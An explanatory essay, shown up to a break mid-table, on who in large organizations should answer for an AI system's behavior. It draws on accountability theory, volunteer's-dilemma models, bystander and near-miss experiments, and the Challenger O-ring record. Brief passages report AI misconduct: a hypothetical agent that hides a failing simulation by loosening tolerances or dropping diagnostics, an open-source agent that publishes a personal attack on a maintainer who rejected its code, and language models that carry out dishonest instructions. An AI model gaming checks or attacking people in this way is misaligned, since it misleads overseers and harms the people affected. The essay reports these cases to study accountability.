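# Assigning ownership of AI system behavior in large organizations

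## What it means to own an AI system's behavior

To own an AI system's behavior is to be the named person in an organization who must answer for how the system acts once people use it. A small team that builds a tool for itself hardly needs such an owner. Assigning one becomes difficult in banks, hospitals, ministries and large software companies, where one firm trains the model, a second group builds a product on it, and others check it, run it and pay for it.

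Suppose a government department runs an assistant that answers questions about welfare benefits, and a small share of its answers state a wrong rule. The vendor can retrain the model but never sees the department's complaints. The product team wrote the model's instructions and can revise them, but it cannot change the model. The legal office knows the possible consequences of a wrong answer but has no access to the logs. Operations staff read the complaints and correct the answers by hand. The executives could cancel the service, but they see a monthly summary in which it looks fine. Each group knows something about the fault or could do something about it, but quite possibly none is responsible for getting it fixed.

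*AI RMF Core* (2023), part of a voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that people in charge of one part of an AI system's lifecycle often lack a full view of the other parts or control over them. Decisions made in one part can also undermine good intentions in another.

### Responsibility, accountability and decision rights

In everyday use, "owning" a system covers several things that a person can hold separately. One is responsibility, the duty to do a task or look after a system. An analyst who must read the assistant's logs every morning has that responsibility but may hold none of the others.

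The idea of accountability comes from public administration. In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), Mark Bovens defines it as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify their conduct to a forum, such as a superior, a court or an audit office. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. These can be as informal as public embarrassment, but Bovens insists that they be possible, because without them the actor is only supplying information. A public dashboard of error rates therefore does not make anyone accountable. Bovens also points out that French, German and Japanese, among other languages, have no exact equivalent for the word and do not separate it from "responsibility". This makes a multinational's AI policy harder to translate.

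A decision right is the recognized power to make a particular decision, such as pausing a system or refusing an update. An engineer with the password has the access needed to switch the assistant off, but does not have the decision right if colleagues would treat doing so as sabotage.

Anyone about to appoint an owner should worry about giving that person accountability without decision rights. In *No One to Blame*, Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) call it nominal responsibility when a person is responsible on paper but lacks the authority to intervene. Dennis Thompson (2017) gives an example from outside AI in *Designing Responsibility*. The official inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001 proposed a National Intelligence Director with personal responsibility for coordinating the American intelligence services, but the director never received the power over budgets and staff that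 the job required. The reverse mismatch, decision rights without accountability to the people affected, is easy to find in AI. A vendor may be free to change a model at any time, and its engineers will answer to their own managers for the change, while the department whose answers have shifted has no say.

The model itself can be ruled out as the accountable party. DeBardeleben (2026), in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems*, argues that engineers can retrain a model, restrict its tools or shut it down, but none of this gives it a personal stake in what happens next. A human operator knows that a bad decision may damage their standing, whereas the consequences of an AI system's actions fall on the people and institutions around it. DeBardeleben also argues that the deployer's legal liability doesn't solve this problem unless the organization turns it into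 controls before the system acts, because liability otherwise mostly takes effect after the damage is done.

### The problem of many hands

Political theorists studied this difficulty long before language models existed. Thompson (1980), in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*, named it the problem of many hands. So many officials contribute to a modern state's decisions, and in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any one of them morally responsible. Thompson rejects the usual remedies, blaming whoever is in charge or blaming the organization as a whole, as distortions. He instead asks whether each person's act or omission helped cause the outcome, and whether that person could have done otherwise or acted under compulsion or in excusable ignorance.

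Much of assigning responsibility is rejecting bad excuses. "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have" sounds more plausible in an office than at home, because colleagues are often interchangeable. But if that excuse clears one colleague, it clears all of them, and nobody is responsible. Not knowing about a particular mistake doesn't excuse executives who should have known that such mistakes were likely, for instance because staff had strong reasons to finish fast. Thompson also recommends describing the harm narrowly. If the harm is described as "the assistant misled the public," no one is obviously responsible, but someone may well be responsible if it is described as "nobody repeated the accuracy tests after the vendor's March update."

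Thompson grants that even after every individual gets a fair share of the blame, the shares may add up to much less than the damage. Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, reply that theorists are too quick to announce such shortfalls, mostly because of their methods. This dispute is about blame after the event, and an organization with a live system can avoid much of it by deciding beforehand who will answer for the system. Thompson reaches this position in 2017, recommending that organizations appoint overseers in advance to watch how the organization works and change it where necessary. If the overseers fail, people will know whom to blame, even when many hands produced the disaster.

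Such overseers need to be independent, so that nobody can pressure them, and well informed. These needs conflict, because the best information tends to come from friendly colleagues inside the organization. Thompson doubts that adding oversight to an existing officer's duties is enough, and wants new offices staffed by people whose specific job is oversight.

When many people contribute to a system, a fault can be left with no one to fix it. Normalization of deviance can stop people from seeing it as a fault at all. An anomaly is behavior that departs from a system's specification or from what people expected of it. Normalization of deviance is the gradual process by which people come to accept repeated anomalies as normal because no disaster has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan, whose study of the space shuttle Challenger made the idea famous, describes in *System Effects* how ambiguous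 the warnings look at the time. They are mixed when a clean run follows a bad one, and weak when the circumstances were so unusual that nobody expects a repeat. Eventually they become routine, and the anomaly seems to be part of how the machine works. If a wrong answer turns up every week and staff correct it by hand each time, the warning has become routine without anyone hiding anything. Appointing an owner may not prevent this, since a person who signs off the same fault each month may be normalizing it on everyone's behalf.

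### Who may count as the owner

A safety owner is a named person answerable for how a particular AI system behaves in use. Organizations give the title of "owner" to people in different positions, several of which do not make someone a safety owner in this sense. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025), a memorandum from the White House budget office, sets out how the US federal government divides these responsibilities. It required every agency to name a chief AI officer, a senior official who oversees AI use across the whole agency. It also specified who reviews, signs and waives what for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. In the table below, the rows for the chief AI officer, risk owner and independent reviewer follow the memorandum's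 rules as issued in April 2025. The other two rows describe the roles in general terms.

| Owner | What this person sees | What this person can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Chief AI officer | The inventory of AI uses, the list of high-impact uses, the waivers | A pilot, by withholding certification; an existing waiver, by revoking it |
| System or use-case owner | Daily performance, complaints, results against targets | A feature or release, within the limits of the vendor's contract |
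| Risk owner | The impact assessment and the reviewer's comments | A deployment, by refusing to sign |
| Independent reviewer | The impact assessment, at the time of review | Nothing directly; the comments go to the person who signs |
| Incident commander | The emergency in progress | The running system, while the emergency lasts |

The chief AI officer has the broadest view of an agency's AI systems but the least detailed knowledge of them. Most of the officer's powers concern paperwork, but they are still real powers. The officer can overrule a colleague's finding that a use is not high-impact, which brings the system under the minimum safeguards. The officer can also grant a waiver, which formally permits a system to operate without meeting a requirement, after a written risk assessment of that system. Vought does not let the officer delegate this power to subordinates, and each waiver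 must be certified again every year. When a high-impact use fails the safeguards and has no waiver, the agency must safely discontinue it. Agencies and their chief AI officers share that duty, which leaves open who actually shuts the system down.

The same officer has to promote AI. The White House's *Eliminating Barriers for Federal Artificial Intelligence Use and Procurement* (2025) describes chief AI officers as "change agents and AI advocates", and also gives them the job of mitigating the risks of higher-impact uses. Before the 2010 Gulf of Mexico spill, one American agency both encouraged offshore drilling and policed its safety. Thompson argues that the promotion would probably have overshadowed the policing even if the agency had not been corrupt. The remedy was to split the tasks. The analogy is a reason to look at what else an owner has to deliver, though it proves nothing about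 AI officers.

A similar tension exists lower in the organization. The International Organization for Standardization's vocabulary, reproduced in the IADC Lexicon's *Risk Owner* entry, defines a risk owner as someone with "the accountability and authority to manage a risk", so accountability alone is not enough. Vought requires agencies to let trained and accountable officials accept risk at the lowest appropriate level, and encourages them to choose officials who are accountable for the mission outcome of the AI use. The use-case owner may therefore also be the risk owner. That person knows the system well and will bear the consequences of its failures, but will also miss their targets if it is switched off.

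The independent reviewer took no part in development and so isn't under that pressure, but can only comment. An incident commander, a title from the emergency services, directs the response to an incident. NIST recommends something similar: organizations should assign responsibility for overriding, disengaging or deactivating an AI system whose performance is inconsistent with its intended use. But somebody first has to declare an incident, and a fault that produces a few bad answers every week never quite prompts anyone to do so.

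An organization that appoints all five adds five more hands. Thompson accepts this but replies that the new hands have precise duties, a reply that holds only if the duties are precise in practice. When the explosion that began the Gulf spill occurred, the workers did not know who was in charge on the rig.

### Why AI faults are hard to assign

With ordinary software, an engineer can often trace a failure to a line of code, and then to whoever wrote it. An AI engineer whom Nguyen and colleagues interviewed contrasted this with AI systems, which are probabilistic, making it difficult to point at anyone. The same question may get a right answer at ten o'clock and a wrong one at eleven. If a product team cannot reproduce a complaint, it can justify closing it.

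When a fault exists only as a rate, people in different positions see different amounts of it. If an assistant gives 20,000 answers a week and one in 500 is wrong, complaints staff face about 40 wrong answers a week. A tester who checks 100 answers has an 82 percent chance (0.998 to the hundredth power) of finding no errors, and would then report in good faith that the system works. If a vendor update raised the error rate from 0.2 to 0.3 percent, the department would need about 39,000 graded answers from before the update and as many from after it to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change at the usual 5 percent significance level. That is nearly two weeks of output on each side. Someone also needs the authority to decide what error rate is tolerable, or the current rate will be accepted by default.

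Often there is no exact specification to measure an AI system's behavior against. DeBardeleben imagines an AI agent told to rescue a failed physics simulation. The agent could get the job to finish by loosening a numerical tolerance or dropping the diagnostic that reports the trouble. Either change would satisfy the instruction but hide evidence that the scientists need. Whether the agent has malfunctioned depends on a requirement that perhaps nobody wrote down, and the person who could have written it may not be the one who gave the instruction.

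An AI system also changes after someone is made its owner. Nguyen and colleagues describe accountability eroding over time as developers hand over to others, models drift and vendors ship updates. One of their interviewees wondered whether a developer who only set the initial parameters is still accountable after the model has learned from new data in production for six months. Customers may also be unable to inspect the system. Vought tells agencies without access to a model, its code or its data to test in other ways, such as querying the service and observing the outputs. Such tests show only how the system behaved at the time.

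In an extreme case, no owner can be found. Nguyen and colleagues examined OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that anyone can run and whose license disclaims liability. After its code contribution to the Python library matplotlib was rejected, one such agent wrote and published a personal attack on one of the library's maintainers. Nobody could identify the agent's human operator for more than a week.

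Nguyen and colleagues conclude from cases like this that some arrangements of people, systems and institutions make accountability impossible "regardless of effort", and that only changing the arrangement helps. If they are right, naming an owner in such an arrangement achieves nothing unless the arrangement also changes. They drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, which is good evidence for identifying mechanisms but poor evidence for judging how common they are. Passages about the diffusion of responsibility within an organization turned up 25 times in the papers and 23 times in the interviews, while passages about nominal responsibility turned up only three times in each. Several of their conditions concern the AI system's own inability to bear blame, which does not prevent an organization from naming a human owner. They also did not follow any organization before and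 after it appointed an owner.

The main question is whether naming an owner leads someone to record and investigate anomalies, and then fix them or stop the system, when the fault would otherwise have continued. If it does, the next question is what decision rights the owner needs, how much of the system they must be able to see, and how independent they must be from the people who need it to keep running.

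## Models and experiments on shared responsibility

Game theorists and psychologists have studied a simplified version of the benefits department's problem, in which any one of several people could deal with a fault alone, but each would prefer a colleague to do it. The theory gives a clear reason to name an owner, but that reason depends on conditions that a real owner may not meet. The experiments only partly support the theory, and in several of them a group with no owner did surprisingly well.

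### The volunteer's dilemma

*Volunteer's Dilemma* (Diekmann, 1985) reduces the situation to a game. Each of N people decides whether to act without knowing what the others have decided. Each person who acts loses c. If at least one person acts, everyone gains b, which is larger than c; otherwise nobody gains anything. In the benefits department, c might be the day it takes to collect the wrong answers and argue with the vendor, and b might be what each colleague gains from avoiding a scandal.

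The best choice depends on what the others do. Someone who knew that a colleague would act should do nothing and receive b without losing c, while someone who knew that nobody else would act should act, because b − c is better than nothing. The game therefore has N Nash equilibria in which one particular person always acts and the others never do. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can do better by changing only their own choice. But Diekmann (1993) points out that a group usually cannot settle on one of these equilibria without coordination.

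If people in identical positions all reason the same way, they end up in a different equilibrium, in which each of them acts with the same probability. Let q be the probability that a given person does nothing. Acting yields b − c for certain. Doing nothing yields b unless the other N − 1 people also do nothing, which happens with probability q^(N−1), so on average it yields b(1 − q^(N−1)). People will leave the choice to chance only if both options are worth the same to them. Setting the two payoffs equal gives

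q^(N−1) = c/b, and so q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1)).

The chance that all N people do nothing is q^N, which equals (c/b)^(N/(N−1)). The table shows the results when acting costs a fifth of what each person stands to gain.

| People who could act | Chance that a given person acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 4% | 64% |
| 5 | 33% | 13% | 54% |
| 10 | 16% | 17% | 51% |
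| 100 | 2% | 20% | 48% |

The first few extra people account for most of the increase in the chance that nobody acts. Going from two people to five more than triples that chance, while going from ten to a hundred adds only about three percentage points, and it never rises above c/b. A department can be visibly busy with faults and still neglect some of them. In a group of ten, two or more people duplicate each other's work about half the time (last column), yet one fault in six gets no attention.

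A ticket queue that picks one person from those who offer would prevent duplicated work, but tasks could still go undone. Bergstrom (2012) showed in *Single-payer Volunteers' Dilemma* that even when only one of the volunteers has to do the job, the chance that nobody acts rises with the size of the group.

### What an owner changes, and on what assumptions

A sole owner who gains b from acting will act whenever c is less than b. Naming an owner gives a larger group the coordination it lacks. Colleagues can stand back because they expect the owner to act, and the owner acts because nobody else will. Nobody has a reason to deviate, so the arrangement can last without anyone becoming more conscientious. This is a good argument for naming owners, but it depends on strong assumptions.

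The owner has to bear enough of the loss to have a reason to fix the fault. Wrong answers about benefits mostly hurt claimants, so the owner may bear only a small part of b. If c is a fifth of b, an owner who would bear less than a fifth of the loss does better to leave the fault alone. This is why the possibility of consequences matters so much in Bovens's definition of accountability.

The owner must also be able to act at roughly the cost, c, that the model assumes. For someone with the recognized power to pause a system, c may be an afternoon's paperwork. Without that power, c includes a quarrel with a senior manager and perhaps a damaged career, and can easily exceed b. Naming an owner without giving them decision rights raises c for the one person everyone else expects to act.

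In the model, a small team that already handles faults fairly well may also get worse when it appoints an overworked owner. Suppose the owner misses a fraction f of faults, and colleagues know this but cannot see which ones. A colleague who steps in gets b − c, while one who stands back gets b(1 − f) on average, which is better as long as f is below c/b. If c/b is 0.2, colleagues will leave everything to an owner who misses 15 percent of faults. Two people with no owner would have missed only 4 percent. A group of ten with no owner would miss 17 percent, so the same owner would be a slight improvement there. A shared log of which faults the owner has dealt with would help colleagues see when to step in, although they would then face the original dilemma among themselves.

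### How people actually play the game

The theory predicts that in larger groups each person is less likely to act, and that it is more likely that nobody does. Experiments have generally confirmed the first prediction but typically not the second, according to a summary in *Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025). In *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma*, Goeree, Holt and Smith (2017) ran the game with groups of different sizes. Individuals volunteered less often in larger groups, but larger groups were also less likely to end up with no volunteer. The researchers attribute this to some randomness in people's choices that the equilibrium leaves out. Some people act even when, by the theory's calculation, they shouldn't, and a large group is likely to contain at least one of them.

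Even the first prediction failed in a setting closer to an office. In *Willingness to volunteer among remote workers is insensitive to the team size*, Hillenbrand, Werner and Winter (2025) hired more than 2,000 people on a German online labor market to rate user comments for hate speech. After the paid job, they told the workers that each team needed one volunteer to rate another 30 comments. Every member of the team would receive €0.90 if anyone volunteered, and nothing otherwise. The workers did not know whether a teammate had already volunteered. Between 51 and 55 percent volunteered, whether the team had 3, 30 or 300 members. About 93 percent could recall their team's size afterwards, so they had not simply missed it.

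Hillenbrand and colleagues also ran a version in which each worker's bonus depended on that worker alone, the closest their experiment came to having an owner. In this version, 68.4 percent agreed to do the extra work, significantly more than in the teams. With no bonus at all, 27.1 percent agreed. Giving people sole responsibility for their own payment therefore made each of them more willing, but when a lone worker declined, as almost a third did, the work was left undone. At the rates observed in the teams, nearly nine in ten teams of three would have had at least one volunteer. A team of 300 would have been virtually certain to have one, but about 150 people would have done a job that needed only one.

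That comparison suggests that giving one person sole responsibility isn't enough. The lone workers stood to lose 90 cents, and many evidently decided that another round of comments wasn't worth the money. An owner whose only stake is a minor item in a performance review is in a similar position. If the aim is for somebody to act, and duplicated work does little harm, a few willing people may do better than one half-hearted owner.

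Two further results from Hillenbrand and colleagues may help explain why staff keep looking after a system that is not formally theirs. In an additional experiment, they told workers that volunteering mattered only for the money, and this time team size did have a significant effect. People apparently act more strategically when the work seems pointless. In the main experiment, workers who thought a teammate would probably volunteer were more likely to volunteer themselves, the opposite of what free riding would produce. If the same holds in offices, people who see their colleagues ignoring complaints may start ignoring them too, and a manager who asks for bug reports that nobody reads is probably encouraging this.

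### Bystanders in emergencies

Psychologists took up the same problem after the 1964 murder of Kitty Genovese in New York. The *New York Times* reported that 38 people had watched or heard the killing and that none had intervened, though later researchers have questioned this account. Commentators blamed apathy and city life. Darley and Latané (1968), in *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, suspected that the number of witnesses was part of the reason, since each could share the duty to help, and the blame for not helping, with the others.

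The experimenters put each participant, a New York University student, alone in a small room to discuss personal problems with other students over an intercom. The other voices were recordings. One of them mentioned being prone to seizures and later appeared to have one, growing louder and incoherent, asking for help and choking. Only one microphone worked at a time, so participants could not find out what anyone else was doing. The experimenters varied how many people each participant thought were listening and timed how long the participant took to leave the room and report the emergency.

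Eighty-five percent of the participants who thought they alone had heard the seizure reported it before the victim's voice cut out, about two minutes after the seizure began. The figure was 62 percent among those who thought one other person was listening, and 31 percent among those who thought four others were. Everyone in the first group eventually reported the seizure, but only 62 percent of those who thought four others were listening ever did. The groups were small, with 13, 26 and 13 people, but the differences are unlikely to be due to chance.

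If listeners decided independently, a victim heard by one, two or five people was about equally likely to get help by the time the voice cut out. Five people who each had a 31 percent chance of reporting by then had an 84 percent chance that at least one of them would. For two people at 62 percent each, the chance was 86 percent. But help took longer to come when there were more listeners. Darley and Latané calculated that after 45 seconds a single listener would have helped in about half of cases, and a group of five in none. The equivalent in an AI team would be a fault that someone eventually reports, but only after it has affected many more people.

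Participants who did nothing still cared what happened to the victim. When the experimenter came in to end the session, many had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right. Darley and Latané thought that most of them were still deciding whether to help. Participants also said that the presence of other listeners had not affected their behavior, although it plainly had. An organization that asks its staff whether they feel less responsible for a shared system should therefore not put much trust in the answers.

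In one variation, the other listener was supposedly a premedical student who had worked in a hospital emergency ward. All five participants in that group reported the seizure, and no more slowly than other participants. The sample is too small to prove much, but Darley and Latané's explanation is plausible. They reasoned that anyone can report an emergency, while treating one takes skill. Similarly, having AI specialists in the building might not discourage a complaints clerk from reporting a bad answer, even if it stops the clerk from trying to correct the cause.

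Later experiments have mostly confirmed that individuals help less when others are present. In *The Bystander-Effect*, Fischer, Krueger and colleagues (2011) combined 105 results from more than 7,700 participants and found an average reduction in helping of about a third of a standard deviation. The effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies, which they attribute to people recognizing danger faster and finding it harder to ignore. It was also weaker when the bystanders knew each other. Familiarity among colleagues should therefore help in a department with a faulty assistant, but a politely worded wrong answer about a benefit rule doesn't look like an emergency, so it may be easier to ignore.

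Surveillance footage provides the most serious challenge to the popular version of the bystander effect. *Would I be Helped?* (Philpot, Liebst and colleagues, 2019) examined footage of 219 public conflicts in Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster, ranging from heated arguments to serious violence. At least one bystander intervened in 90.9 percent of them, for instance by holding back an aggressor or making calming gestures. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four intervened, so victims usually got help even though most bystanders did nothing. Each extra bystander raised the odds that someone would intervene by about 10 percent.

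This result makes it hard to argue that shared responsibility normally ends in nobody acting, but it does not refute Darley and Latané. The footage cannot show whether the same people would have intervened faster alone, and Philpot and colleagues did not try to test that. They also used a broad definition of intervention, and many of the bystanders may have been drinking. Someone in a crowd is quite likely to help when a problem is loud and everyone can see it and each other. These conditions are absent when an AI fault appears as one wrong answer in 500, spread over several people's inboxes.

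### Why a clean record reassures too much

Diffusion of responsibility can explain why people leave a known fault to others, but it can't explain the normalization of deviance. That stems partly from a statistical mistake, in which people treat a run of successes as stronger evidence of safety than it is.

Suppose a system has run n times without failing, and that the runs are independent and each has the same chance p of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is then (1 − p)^n. Statisticians usually take the highest plausible failure rate to be the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives a p of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is why the result is called the rule of three.

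Before the Challenger disaster in 1986, NASA had flown 24 shuttle missions without losing a shuttle. For the loss rate, the rule of three gives a 95 percent upper bound of 3/24, or 12.5 percent, and the exact calculation gives 11.7 percent. The flights alone therefore could not rule out losing one shuttle in every eight or nine launches, though this bound is not an estimate of the true rate. At a lower but still alarming loss rate of 3 percent, NASA would have had 24 safe flights in a row almost half the time.

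The same calculation can also estimate future risk. The Honest Broker's *Lost in Space* (2024) recalls a September 2002 opinion article that used the shuttle program's history and the binomial distribution to predict the loss of another shuttle. If each flight has a 2 percent chance of disaster, a program that plans 100 more flights has an 87 percent chance of at least one disaster.

For AI systems, the number of trials is much larger, but so is the number of uses. An assistant that answers 3,000 test questions correctly may still be wrong once in a thousand answers, which would mean 20 wrong answers a week in a service that gives 20,000. The rule also assumes that p stays constant, so strictly speaking n goes back to zero whenever the vendor updates the model.

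### Near misses

An organization with no disasters on record may still have had many near misses, which are events that could have caused serious harm but did not. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, found that near misses often make people less careful, although in principle they should serve as warnings.

In their first study, participants rated a project manager whose decisions had led to a successful mission, a near miss or a failure. The participants were students, NASA employees and NASA contractors. They rated the manager who had a near miss about the same as the successful one, and rated only the failed manager significantly differently. The NASA participants also tended to treat luck as competence, despite their experience.

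In the second set of studies, participants had to make a risky choice themselves. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley gave both groups data about failures but added a final paragraph about near misses for only one group. That group tended to choose the riskier option. This could be a reasonable response, since surviving a hazard is some evidence that it is less dangerous than one thought. Dillon and Tinsley considered this explanation and concluded that people felt safer without necessarily lowering their estimate of the probability of failure. If that is right, giving an owner accurate failure rates will not be enough, since the owner may accept them and still feel comfortable because nothing has happened yet.

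Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, found that people made riskier choices when they interpreted a near miss as a disaster that did not occur, and were more inclined to take precautions when they interpreted it as a disaster that almost happened. The pattern held for hurricane evacuation, cruises in hurricane season and deep-water drilling, and among people with different amounts of expertise. An incident log could describe the same event as "staff corrected the answer before it went out" or "a claimant nearly lost a month's rent", and an organization can choose which description to record.

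Some evidence suggests that a sense of accountability helps people recognize near misses. In three studies reported in *Using organizational messages to improve the recognition of near-miss events on projects* (Dillon, Tinsley and Rogers, 2014), MBA students and NASA managers and contractors examined near misses more critically after subtle prompts that stressed accountability, the importance of the project or aversion to risk. Similarly, ScienceBlog describes an analysis of in-flight anomalies on uncrewed NASA missions from 1989 to 2010, in which NASA recognized near misses better when its leaders emphasized safety and the significance of the projects. However, leaders may emphasize safety most when everyone is already worried, for instance after an accident, so that worry may explain part of the improvement. Nobody was assigned ownership in either case, and the prompts lasted for only one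 experiment, while an owner may have to examine the same fault every month for years.

### When accountability improves judgment

Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed experiments on accountability in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999). In a typical experiment, participants make a judgment, and some learn that they will have to justify it to another person. Lerner and Tetlock concluded that having to justify a judgment sometimes makes people think harder and more self-critically, sometimes makes no difference, and sometimes makes their thinking worse.

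People were most self-critical when they learned, before forming an opinion, that they would answer to someone whose views they did not know. It also helped if that person was well informed, cared about accuracy and had a legitimate reason to ask. When people knew what the audience wanted to hear, they tended to move toward it. When they had already committed to a position, expecting to explain it mostly led them to look for reasons they had been right.

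An ordinary corporate owner meets few of the favorable conditions. The owner usually knows that the boss wants the system to stay up. If the owner also approved the launch, every later anomaly could mean that the approval was a mistake, and people become defensive in that situation. This suggests that the person who judges a recurring fault should not be the person who first accepted it, and that owners should write down, before launch, what would justify stopping the system. This is an extrapolation, since nobody in these experiments was running an AI system, but the psychology involved is ordinary.

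Lerner and Tetlock also distinguish accountability for process, where people must justify how they reached a decision, from accountability for outcome, where others judge them by how the decision turned out. Process accountability more often led people to weigh the evidence evenly. People accountable for outcomes were more likely to persist with a failing plan, presumably because abandoning it would mean admitting the loss.

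Outcomes are also a poor measure of an owner's care when failures are rare. Suppose a careless owner runs a system with a 1 percent chance of a serious failure each week, and a careful owner reduces that chance to half a percent. Over a year, 59 percent of the careless owners and 77 percent of the careful ones will have clean records. An executive who rewards clean records will mostly be rewarding luck, as Dillon and Tinsley's participants did when they rated project managers. The executive would learn much more by asking whether the owner investigated last month's anomalies.

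Process accountability can also fail, because people who know which documents an auditor will ask for can produce them without doing the thinking. An executive can reduce this problem by picking a few anomalies at random and asking what the owner did about each, which is harder to prepare for than a checklist. But owners also have to be judged partly on outcomes, because an owner whose system keeps giving people the wrong benefits is not doing the job, even if the records are impeccable.

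### When extra overseers make things worse

An organization is tempted to appoint a second owner in case the first misses something, just as engineers add backups. If two independent reviewers each miss 10 percent of faults, only 1 percent of faults will get past both.

Scott Sagan, a political scientist known for work on nuclear accidents, criticized this reasoning in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), a paper on whether more guards would make nuclear facilities more secure. Unlike a mechanical backup, a guard who knows that others are on duty may pay less attention. Sagan calls this social shirking, a form of the bystander effect. Extra protection can also encourage an organization to take greater risks, and the extra people can share a weakness or introduce new ways to fail.

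Adding a second reviewer does harm only if diligence drops sharply. If one reviewer working alone misses 10 percent of faults, two reviewers who miss faults independently do worse only if each misses more than about 32 percent, since 0.32 squared is roughly 0.1. With five reviewers, each could miss 63 percent and the group would still match the lone reviewer. People do sometimes slacken that much. In the seizure experiment, 15 percent of lone listeners had not reported by the time the voice cut out, compared with 69 percent of participants who believed they were one of five listeners. If five people each failed to report at that rate independently, all five would fail about 16 percent of the time, so the victim would be about as likely to get help as with a single listener.

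Shirking alone may only cancel the benefit of extra reviewers, but the other problems can make extra reviewers harmful. Five officials who all rely on the same vendor's test results will miss the same faults however hard they work. If executives relax the limits on a system because five people have signed for it, the public may be less safe than with one reviewer. The sensible remedy is to give each reviewer something different to check and a separate source of information, and to make clear which of them has to act.

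### Delegating to an AI system

Responsibility can also shift from a person to a machine. Nils Köbis and colleagues studied one form of this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants in their die-roll experiments could earn more by reporting higher numbers than they had rolled. Some delegated the reporting to a machine, which they could direct, for example, by writing an explicit rule, choosing its training data, or setting a general goal between accuracy and profit.

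People asked for more cheating when they could do so indirectly, by choosing the training data or the goal, rather than spelling it out. It made little difference whether the experimenters required them to delegate or let them choose. In further experiments, participants gave written instructions to large language models or human agents, and the models were far more likely to carry out fully dishonest ones. Task-specific guardrails reduced this compliance but usually did not eliminate it.

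The die-roll result has a close parallel in how organizations configure AI systems, although lying about a die roll for money differs from neglecting a known fault. A manager who tells an assistant to resolve as many inquiries as possible has not told it to give confident answers to doubtful questions, and can sincerely deny having wanted that. Requiring an owner to approve explicit rules for doubtful cases would remove some of the vagueness that makes this denial possible. It might also remove a useful human check, since a clerk can refuse an improper instruction or complain about it.

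### From the laboratory to the bureaucracy

Experiments leave out some of what makes a bureaucracy difficult. Darley and Latané gave every participant the same information and the same easy remedy, a short walk down a corridor. The benefits department splits the information and the remedy between different groups. Perhaps only one of ten people in a bureaucracy could fix the fault, and setting N to ten in the formula for N volunteers would then count nine people who could not.

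The experiments also tend to last only minutes. Colleagues who work together for years can take turns, remember who never does, and complain about it. They can also settle into a custom where the operations staff always correct the answers by hand, and eventually forget that this was meant to be temporary. Hillenbrand and colleagues chose anonymous online workers to exclude reputations and personal relationships, which let them isolate the effect of team size but made the setting very unlike an office.

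The experiments also leave out rank. No participant had a superior who had promised a minister the system by June, and nobody's promotion depended on leaving the seizure unreported. Dillon and Tinsley recruited people from NASA, so their results are harder to dismiss as peculiar to students, but their participants rated an imaginary project manager, which is much easier than telling a real one to stop.

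Above all, none of these experimenters compared a group given a named owner with the power to stop a system to a similar group without one. Researchers who study bank risk officers can at least observe real appointments, but banks choose when to make them, and often make them because something has already gone wrong.

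## NASA's accident inquiries and the reforms that followed

The losses of the space shuttles Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003 are among the best-documented cases of an organization tolerating a known fault until it killed people. Unlike the experiments, these cases involved rank, deadlines, and colleagues who had worked together for years. Both faults had people assigned to them. Before the Challenger accident, one manager had the recognized power to forbid launches because of the fault. He did forbid them, but then waived his own prohibition for six flights in a row.

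### O-ring damage before Challenger

Each shuttle took off with two solid-fuel boosters, which the contractor Morton Thiokol built in segments. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint between segments against the burning gas inside, with the second ring as a backup. On January 28, 1986, a joint in Challenger's right booster failed. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people aboard.

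A presidential commission led by William Rogers, a former secretary of state, investigated the accident. According to its *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident*, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas even to touch the O-rings. The design therefore allowed for no damage to them.

The first warning came in 1977, when Thiokol pressurized a booster case with water. The designers had expected the joint to close under pressure, but it opened by up to 0.052 inch, which reduced the squeeze on the rings. An engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama, which managed the boosters, called leaving the design unchanged "unacceptable". Thiokol doubted that the test proved much. A Marshall branch chief signed memos of protest in 1978 and 1979, and the Commission found no reply to either.

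In December 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup ring might not seal once the joint had opened. They moved the joint from "Criticality 1R" (R for redundant) to "Criticality 1", meaning a single failure could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such a part, so the program needed a waiver. A headquarters official signed it on March 28, 1983, a week before the next launch. Two managers told the Commission's staff that NASA approved the waiver so that the flight could go ahead. The official denied that this was the reason. Many managers continued to assume that the backup would nearly always work.

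| Flight | What inspectors found | What managers did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 (STS-2) | First erosion of a primary ring, 0.053 inch deep | Left it out of the headquarters review for the next flight |
| February 1984 (41-B) | Eroded primary rings in two joints | Calculated a maximum possible erosion and kept flying |
| January 1985 (51-C) | Hot gas past primary rings; first sign of heat on a backup ring; coldest launch so far, with the rings at 53°F | Called the condition "not desirable but acceptable" in substance, and kept flying |
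| April 1985 (51-B) | A primary ring eroded 0.171 inch and never sealed; its backup eroded 0.032 inch | Imposed a launch constraint, then waived it for each flight |
| October 1985 (61-A) | Erosion in one joint, hot gas past the primary rings in two others | Did not mention it in the headquarters review for the next flight |

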